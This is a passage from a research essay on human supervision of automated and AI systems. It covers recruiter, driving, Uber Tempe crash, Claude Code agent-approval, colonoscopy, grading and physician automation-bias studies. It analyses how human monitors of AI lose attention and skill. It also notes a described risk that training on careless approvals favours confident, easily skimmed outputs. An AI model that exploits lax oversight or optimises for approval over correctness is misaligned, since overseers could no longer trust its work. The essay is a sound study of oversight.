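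This experiment compared constant reliability with variable reliability. It suggests that people monitor a system less carefully when its reliability is constant, even if its failure rate isn't especially low. People often cite the experiment as proof that reliable machines make people careless, but it didn't compare high reliability with low.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard Business School, tested the effect of AI quality directly. His model assumes that a worker makes an effort only if the AI is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose checking is worth the effort to her only when the chance of an error is above 20%. She will check a recommendation that has a 25% chance of being wrong, but accept one that has a 15% chance. If checking always reveals the right answer, she will be right every time with the weaker AI and only 85% of the time with the better one.

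In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He could score their decisions because the applicants' data came from an international survey that had tested their skills. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The instructions told them roughly how accurate their AI was. They judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 more without feedback for a bonus of up to $20.

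| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a statistically significant difference. They did not open significantly more sections of the applications. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's headline result, that people did better with the weaker AI, is based on a ten-point score that also counts how confident the recruiters were. The gap on that score is larger but only borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

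The 53% in the table is also strangely low. Two judges who are each right 75% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would agree on about 63% of cases. Recruiters with the weaker AI therefore agreed with it less often than they would have without seeing its advice. Some may have deliberately contradicted it.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite practical conclusion from the same numbers. The better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, while the recruiters who worked with it were right 74% of the time. He thinks the recruiters interfered too much and that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also points out that the instructions not only gave different accuracy figures for the two AIs but also described the better one as performing "very well" and the weaker one "well", so the wording may have affected how hard people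 worked. He expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the results for time but not those for accuracy.

Collins is right about this task. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so more effort was unlikely to improve on the better system. The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time on cases when they believe the AI is better, but poor evidence that this makes the final decisions worse. The paper also does not report what share of the AI's errors the recruiters caught. Lost effort would matter more where the reviewer has information that the system lacks, such as that a candidate's certificate is forged.

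Habits formed with a helpful system may also persist after it starts to fail. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on different kinds of AI assistance. People relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article, written for policymakers, gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. These people had probably stopped examining the answers. A stricter criterion for flagging an error is a less likely explanation, because an obvious error is strong evidence to anyone who examines it.

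## What happens to supervisors' attention and skill over months and years?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than a few hours, but a person may supervise the same system for years. Over that time she may pay less attention to it and may lose the skills she needs to recognise a fault or take over. Researchers know more about attention than about skill, and their most detailed records come from cars.

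### Four weeks in a partly automated car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent volunteers around Boston a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and Pilot Assist, which adds steering that keeps the car in its lane. Drivers who use Pilot Assist still have to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel, so they are supervisors on the loop.

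*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reported results for ten drivers. An earlier IIHS press release, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), had described 20, half of whom drove a Range Rover. IIHS later found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo footage. The researchers recoded all of it and left out the Range Rover drivers, whose footage had not gone through the same checks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the original ten drivers and added 19 Volvo drivers.

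*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the manuscript of the 2025 paper, describes the method. Each volunteer had about 90 minutes of training and then used the car as if it were their own. Cameras filmed the drivers, and for each second of motorway driving above 25 mph, analysts noted whether the driver had both hands off the wheel or was doing something else that needed hands and eyes. In 2021 the researchers had counted only using a phone or the car's controls as such distractions, but the later analysis added eating, drinking, grooming, reading and reaching for things.

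The researchers compared the first two weeks with the last two. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the drivers fell into three groups, each with a different version. Each cell in the table gives the figure for weeks 1–2, then for weeks 3–4.

| | Group A: original software | Group B: after the first update | Group C: after both updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
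| Time distracted, driving manually | 12.1% → 16.8% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 15.2% → 18.7% |
| Time distracted, with Pilot Assist | 5.7% → 18.8% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% |
| Both hands off the wheel, with Pilot Assist | 0.5% → 6.2% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 2.0% |
| Hours driven with Pilot Assist, whole group | 1.6 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 0.6 | 18.0 → 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B started out more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but the share of time they were distracted while using it then more than tripled. By the end, group A was about as distracted with the system as when driving manually, and chance could explain the remaining gap. Some of the increase was therefore a return to ordinary habits once the system no longer felt new. Group B's rate rose to about two and a half times its manual rate. Almost all of this was eating, grooming and similar activities, and these drivers handled phones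 and controls less than before.

The first ten drivers went from having their hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time to 6.2%, while group B hardly ever took their hands off. According to IIHS's correction notice, the first ten drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the later analysis of the same drivers, the odds rose almost tenfold between the two periods, and the figure of 17 comes from comparing the last two weeks with manual driving. IIHS may have mixed up the two comparisons in its notice.

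These increases are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes, so a quarter of that time is only nine minutes, and one or two drivers could account for much of it. The estimates are therefore imprecise. Group B's odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 4.4, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 15.8. Group A's rose by a factor of 3.3, but the interval just includes no change. Some drivers also tried the system and then stopped using it, so the later figures come from those who liked it.

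Group C provided far more data and showed no gradual change. From the first two weeks onwards, its drivers were distracted about a third of the time when using Pilot Assist, twice as much as when driving manually. Software updates may have affected these results. A researcher who tested the first update reported that the car now kept steering in places where it had previously stopped steering, such as exits without lane markings. The second update made the warning to hold the wheel more insistent, which might explain why hands-off episodes in the last two weeks averaged 3.8 seconds in group C and 11.1 seconds in group A.

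However, the researchers had also changed how they recruited and trained people. To join group C, people needed a minimum weekly motorway mileage instead of a daily commute. Their training stressed the benefits of the systems, while the earlier groups had heard more about the limits. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the software.

The amount of use might explain the difference between the groups better than the software does. In the driving that the researchers analysed, drivers in groups A and B used Pilot Assist for an average of 16 to 18 minutes over four weeks. Group C's drivers averaged two hours in the first fortnight, so they may have become comfortable with it within days, and a two-week average would hide that. Reagan and colleagues (2025) also suggest that frequent driving on roads where the system works well encouraged early distraction. If so,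 managers could better predict when supervisors are likely to relax by counting hours of trouble-free operation instead of weeks in the job.

The trial recorded drivers' hand and eye behavior but did not measure whether they missed hazards. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that, other things being equal, eating at the wheel should be safer when the car is steering, although nobody has shown that it is. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which people using partial automation turned to other activities and then did not recover when the system failed, even though the instructions had told them to watch for such a failure.

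McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers on set routes just after introducing them to partial automation, and again after six weeks of ordinary use. At the second test, the drivers' mental workload was higher with the automation than without it, and it had fallen since the first test only on the simpler of the motorways. Supervising a car in difficult traffic may remain hard work even for people who are used to it.

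### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car testing Uber's self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a thorough public account of how the driver failed to supervise the system.

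The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that it wouldn't react to false alarms, and not to brake hard at all if that could no longer prevent a crash. From then on, only the operator could do anything. She had looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up again with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

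The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In-car video showed that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put the phone. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She had worked for Uber since June 2017, had completed a three-week training programme and had driven this route 73 times with the system in control. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

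The operator had probably learned to expect nothing to happen. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times by then, and the NTSB describes her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". It ruled out fatigue and intoxication as causes. The vigilance decrement also explains little, because her attention did not fade while she was trying to concentrate. The show was already playing when the trip began, and the system had been driving for only about 19 minutes.

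That is a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had looked at video of her earlier shifts, so they could not establish whether she had watched the road carefully in her first weeks and gradually stopped, or had used her phone from the day she first drove alone.

She was not the only operator to break Uber's ban on phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators doing so, gave nine of them further training and dismissed the other nine. Supervisors rarely watched the in-car video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation, which nobody had done in her case. Other operators probably went undetected too.

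Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and she had no colleague beside her who might have spotted the pedestrian or objected to the phone.

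Uber had also removed a technical safeguard. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also added cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

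### Less approving, more interrupting

Software developers now supervise AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little instruction between them. In early 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, still asked users to approve each action by default. Users could instead turn on automatic approval, watch the agent work and interrupt it when they wanted to, which moved them from in the loop to on the loop.

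Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users who had signed up since September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), and more experienced users in about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the 40% figure applies at roughly 750 sessions. The study appeared in February, so users who had completed that many must have averaged about five sessions a day.

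Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they change how they supervise, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. They may instead simply be checking less. The Decoder notes that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns.

The rise in interruptions is the best evidence for Anthropic's interpretation. If experienced users had stopped watching, they should have interrupted less often. Giving up step-by-step approval may not reduce scrutiny much anyway. Anthropic has since made a form of automatic approval the default on several subscription plans. It reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of the agent's requests, and it suspects that many of them click without reading.

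But only some interruptions catch errors. According to The Decoder's summary, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% share was the same at every level of experience, these informative or corrective interruptions rose from 1.6% of turns to about 2.9%.

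Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, but whether they catch a larger share of its errors depends on how many turns needed correcting, which Anthropic did not measure. They probably give the agent harder tasks, and Anthropic found that people interrupt more when tasks are complex. If the agent goes wrong twice as often on those tasks, experienced users catch a slightly smaller share of its errors than beginners do.

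The two averages also don't show that the same people use automatic approval and interrupt often. Suppose half of the experienced users turn on automatic approval and stop watching, while the other half watch every step and interrupt often. The averages would look the same as if everyone had become relaxed but alert. They don't show how individuals changed either, because people who disliked the agent presumably left before they reached hundreds of sessions.

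In the same study, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. But among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. As Anthropic points out, approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but this also means that people are less involved in the work that is hardest to check.

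Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers are comfortable leaving it alone, so its interpretation of the data deserves some caution. The data still make it unlikely that experienced users as a group have stopped watching, but they don't show whether a developer would notice a dangerous command more or less often after 750 sessions than in her first week.

### Losing the skill to take over

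The operator in Tempe could still drive, and she could probably have stopped the car if she had looked up three seconds earlier. But paying attention isn't enough if a supervisor no longer knows how to do the work. Losing a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice is usually called *deskilling*.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem, mainly in industrial plants and aircraft, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner by the time she has to take over. The job is also harder than normal at that point, because something unusual has gone wrong. And because she has only been watching, she must first work out what the plant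 has been doing for the past hour, which an operator controlling it by hand would already know.

Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by doing it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. This makes the problem easy to overlook, because an organisation's experienced staff can supervise the automation well for ten years, and only when they retire does the organisation discover that their replacements lack the skills.

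When a reviewer of single outputs loses skill, her sensitivity falls. The reviewer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2 and an error rate of 1%, caught 44% of the errors at the best possible threshold. If lack of practice reduces her d′ to 1.5, she catches about 22% at her new best threshold. Her approval rate rises only from 98.0% to 98.7%, so her employer would hardly notice that she misses far more errors.

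The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. It compares examinations that doctors carried out without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

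This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The two periods involved different patients, and nobody knows how many growths the doctors missed in either. Critics also pointed out that the centres did many more colonoscopies after the tool arrived, which could have left doctors with less time or energy for each one.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill these doctors had built over thousands of examinations. If the AI did cause the drop, a change of habit seems more likely to me than lost ability. Doctors who get used to a box appearing around each growth may search less actively when no box can appear. That habit might be quick to reverse, while lost skill would need retraining, and the study can't distinguish between the two.

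In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and learn about the subject. They also lose track of what the agent is doing and begin to rely on shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. People new to a field may never acquire the expertise that checking requires.

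Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on how users respond. If tired or inattentive users approve plans that merely read well, and the company counts each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. These summaries make careful checking even harder, so the next round of approvals is even less informative. They present this as a risk and offer no experiment that shows the whole loop.

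Their slogan is wrong about what causes skill loss, or is at least too broad. According to Bainbridge, people lose skill because a machine does the work, not because they check it. A doctor who reads every scan before seeing the software's answer stays in practice while overseeing the software, but she loses that practice if she sees only the scans it flags. Mitchell and colleagues implicitly accept this, since they recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.

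One objection is that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to get used to them. These differences might make adaptation difficult, but they don't show that people fail to adapt. The rise in interruptions among Claude Code's users is weak evidence that some of them do adapt. Much of the evidence against adaptation is also indirect, because it doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss. It includes developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and an early study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions.

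Very few studies follow the same people for more than a month, and fewer still test them on known errors. The IIHS trial stopped after four weeks. McDonnell and colleagues retested their drivers after six weeks, but measured workload rather than testing them on known errors. Anthropic's data cover up to five months of use but don't show which actions were wrong, and Budzyń and colleagues could not count the growths doctors missed. Claims about what happens after years of supervision rest mainly on Bainbridge's reasoning and on accidents.

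A study could settle the matter by testing the same reviewers when they start, after six months and after a year, each time on fresh material with known errors. Each round would need about 80 errors to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share that reviewers catch, so the researchers would probably have to plant them. The reviewers should do part of each test without the machine. If they get worse only when they can see its answers, they are probably relying on it too much. If they also get worse without it, they are losing the skill.

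## Why do experts who examine a wrong output still accept it?

An attentive, experienced reviewer can examine a wrong output and still approve it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

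| Readers | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions will have raised the scores in the middle column, and readers with no suggestion would presumably have scored somewhere in between. A hospital would also probably expect a real tool to have a far lower error rate than 12 in 40. But readers might miss a larger share of that tool's errors, since people tend to miss more of them when they are rare.

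### How advice shapes a judgement

A teacher who sees an AI grader's suggested mark of 5 out of 10 before she reads a student's answer starts from that number. She moves up or down from it as she reads, but people tend to stop adjusting too soon, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. The suggestion also affects what she looks for. She expects a half-right answer, so she notices the gaps that would justify taking off five marks. If she still has doubts, she has to decide whether she or the grader is more likely to be wrong, and she may defer to a grader with a good reputation.

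*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which Orson Xu and colleagues asked nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, to diagnose skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, as anchoring would predict. Cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers record their own answer first, is meant to reduce this effect.

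Advice can also lead people to look for less evidence. In a discussion of language models in medicine, *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that people with an automated cue are less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. It also cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases.

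Later evidence may not correct a first impression. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians give a medicine to a series of fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled each patient as highly or barely sensitive to the medicine. The medicine worked equally well in both groups, so the physicians could have learned from the outcomes that the labels were wrong, but they struggled to do so. One possible reason is that a physician who expects a patient to respond counts a recovery as confirmation and a failure as bad luck.

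An explanation can make people trust an AI's answer more without making the answer any better. In Xu's experiment, the AI's written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis, though medical students deferred to the AI more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

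### Teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece on an error they could find by counting. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

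For about half of the teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the student deserved 8 and the suggested mark of 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the student deserved 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark. Goulas and colleagues measured how far this mark was above or below the deserved one and called the difference the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

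| | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh error (deserved 8, given 5) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient error (deserved 2, given 5) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The remaining unfairness was 22% larger under the AI label (95% interval about 8% to 36%), and this result applies only to harsh errors. The 22% comes from a difference of 0.30 after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, education and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the adjustment should have made little difference, so the gap between the two estimates leaves the exact size of the effect uncertain.

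The effect is small when measured in marks. If all the deviations were downward, a student who deserved 8 would have received about 6.6 when teachers thought a colleague had done the grading and 6.4 when they thought an AI had. Even when they thought it was a colleague, teachers left almost half of the three-mark error in place.

For lenient errors, the label made no statistically significant difference, though the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh errors. When Goulas and colleagues analysed both kinds of error together, however, the AI label's effect differed significantly between them. Teachers may still have corrected lenient errors poorly. Their average gap was larger than for harsh errors, although a few very generous marks could account for that, since a teacher can overshoot a deserved 2 by much more than a deserved 8.

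Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the AI label's effect. The teachers rated the grader on qualities such as ability and responsibility after marking, so a teacher who had already left the harsh mark in place may have rated the grader as competent to justify her decision. In a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%, which add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap.

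The paper is inconsistent about these ratings too. It reports that teachers thought human graders were more able than AI in both scenarios, but it explains the result in the harsh scenario by saying that the AI label made the grader seem more competent. The difference in perceived ability was smaller when the marks were harsh. That fits the idea that strictness helps an AI's reputation, but it doesn't show that teachers thought the AI was more able than a human grader.

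Monash Business School also emphasises that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI. The estimated effect was 0.46 for teachers under 51 and close to zero for older ones. But the intervals for some of these groups overlap and the paper advises caution about the differences, so they are a poor basis for deciding who should review AI outputs.

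The experiment made the error unusually easy to find, so the teachers had enough information, but they had little reason to try. Each completed survey earned a €0.50 donation to charity, and no real student depended on the mark. Some teachers may have left the 5 without counting, in which case they失 failed to examine the output rather than misjudging it after examination.

### Physicians trained to question the AI

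For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with access to ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The researchers intended these errors to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor, according to MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

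Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 percentage points, but Qazi and colleagues report a difference of 14.0 because their statistical model adjusts for other differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily give one an advantage. The adjustment implies that the group given planted errors would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the other if neither had seen errors, so the raw gap understates the harm. The two figures are compatible, since 11.6 falls within the 95% interval for the adjusted difference, which runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points.

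The accuracy of physicians' single leading diagnosis, measured separately from the main score, was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The raw gap was 14.4 points. After adjustment it was 18.3 points, compared with an adjusted gap of 14.0 on the main score. The main score also depends heavily on the leading diagnosis, which is worth up to 18 points under the registration, while most other parts of an answer are worth only about one.

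These averages make each wrong recommendation look less harmful than it was. If the averages cover all six cases, and the planted errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the altered cases averaged about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the rest, physicians who did consult it lost about 33 points per altered case. This estimate is rough because some of them may have consulted it for only some cases.

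The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune, but it can't show whether training helped, because every participant had been trained. Untrained physicians might have done worse. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), the physician Sam Ashoo nonetheless interprets the trial as showing that training made no difference. Ashoo also describes a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

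### Would the same error from a colleague mislead as much?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who read the same flawed diagnosis in a colleague's notes or a textbook might also have got the case wrong. If so, the trial measured the effect of bad information rather than automation bias.

The objection is valid for this trial. The pre-registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specifies only two groups, and both received advice from ChatGPT. The trial shows that wrong AI advice does harm, but no group received the same errors from a human, so it cannot show whether people followed the advice because it came from a machine. Dratsch's experiment has the same limitation.

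To separate the two explanations, researchers have to keep the advice the same and randomly vary whether people are told it came from a human or an AI. Ideally, another group would receive no advice. Comparing that group with people who were told their wrong advice came from a human would show how much harm the error does by itself. Comparing the human and AI labels would show how much the AI's reputation adds.

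Goulas and colleagues did the second comparison, and most of their result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The average gap for harsh errors was 1.58 under the AI label and 1.38 under the human label. The study had no group that marked without seeing a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the 1.38 was due to the suggestion and how much to ordinary disagreement about marks.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection and asked them to judge each case before and after seeing a diagnostic result. The result was equally accurate for everyone, but the researchers presented it to some physicians as an AI prediction and to others as a dipstick test, a familiar strip of paper that changes colour in urine. Physicians changed their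 beliefs 41% less in response to the AI. If a dipstick result would have raised a physician's estimate of the chance of infection from 40% to 70%, the same result from the AI would have raised it to only about 58%.

In a randomised study, internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought an AI or a human specialist had written them (*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, 2026).

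Labeling advice as AI-generated can make experts defer to it more, defer to it less or have no effect, and there is little evidence that experts generally trust a machine more than a colleague. Much of what is called automation bias is probably a more general difficulty in resisting plausible wrong advice. If so, warning reviewers specifically about AI would do little to solve most of the problem. But the experiments that tested these labels changed only the label. In ordinary work, an AI can also give fluent advice on every case and repeat the same mistake across thousands of them, which few colleagues could do.

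### Experts who give the AI too little weight

Good AI advice often fails to bring experts close to the AI's own accuracy, which suggests that they don't simply defer to it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions for some cases and, for others, contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were statistically independent of their own information.

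A formula shows why this second mistake matters. Before looking at a scan, a radiologist has some odds in mind that the patient is ill. She should multiply them by the strength of each new piece of evidence, meaning how many times more likely that evidence is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Her final odds are

odds after = odds before × L_own × (L_AI)^w

where L_own is the strength of her own reading, L_AI is the strength of the AI's prediction, and w is the weight she gives the AI. A weight of 1 means that she treats the prediction as entirely new evidence, and 0 means that she ignores it.

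Suppose 10% of patients are ill, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction each multiply those odds by 6. If the two are independent, the chance of illness is 80%. If the AI has only picked up the same shadow she saw, its prediction adds nothing and the chance is 40%. If that shadow is harmless, the AI's agreement makes her more confident in a mistake. Always giving the AI half weight would bring her to 62%, which relies on it too little when the two are independent and too much when they aren't.

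Huang and colleagues found the same combination. About a third of their physicians largely ignored the AI. Those who used it treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, which they were not, and when another result repeated the same information as the AI's, they counted that information twice. In this setting, these mistakes led physicians to prescribe more antibiotics.

Studies of language models have found similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a later trial of 60 physicians with AI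 training. Access to a model raised their scores from 42.6% to 71.4%, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must have rejected or overlooked a lot of correct advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from ordinary consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance, and an automated classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments. That may be right, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if its assessments matched what they would have written anyway.

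### What decides between over-reliance and under-reliance

The same behaviour can look like over-reliance in one study and under-reliance in another. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. The reviewer accepts the AI's answer 70% of the time, regardless of who is right. She accepts 56 of the AI's 80 right answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. She corrects the other 6 wrong answers, so her final answer is right in 62 cases.

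A researcher who looks only at the AI's wrong answers will find that the physician accepted 70% of them, and will call this over-reliance. Another researcher, who compares the physician with the AI alone, will find that she would have been right in 80 cases if she had always accepted its answer, and will call this under-reliance. Qazi and colleagues planted errors and found that physicians trusted the AI too much, while the two trials that compared physicians with an unaltered and very capable model found that they trusted it too little. These results are compatible, and the physicians could have behaved the same way in all three studies.

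Changing her criterion, or general level of trust, would only exchange one kind of mistake for the other. If she gave way 90% of the time, she would be right in 74 cases but would accept 18 of the 20 wrong answers. If she gave way 30% of the time, she would accept only 6 wrong answers but be right in 38 cases. To improve on both counts, she needs greater sensitivity, which means giving way more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

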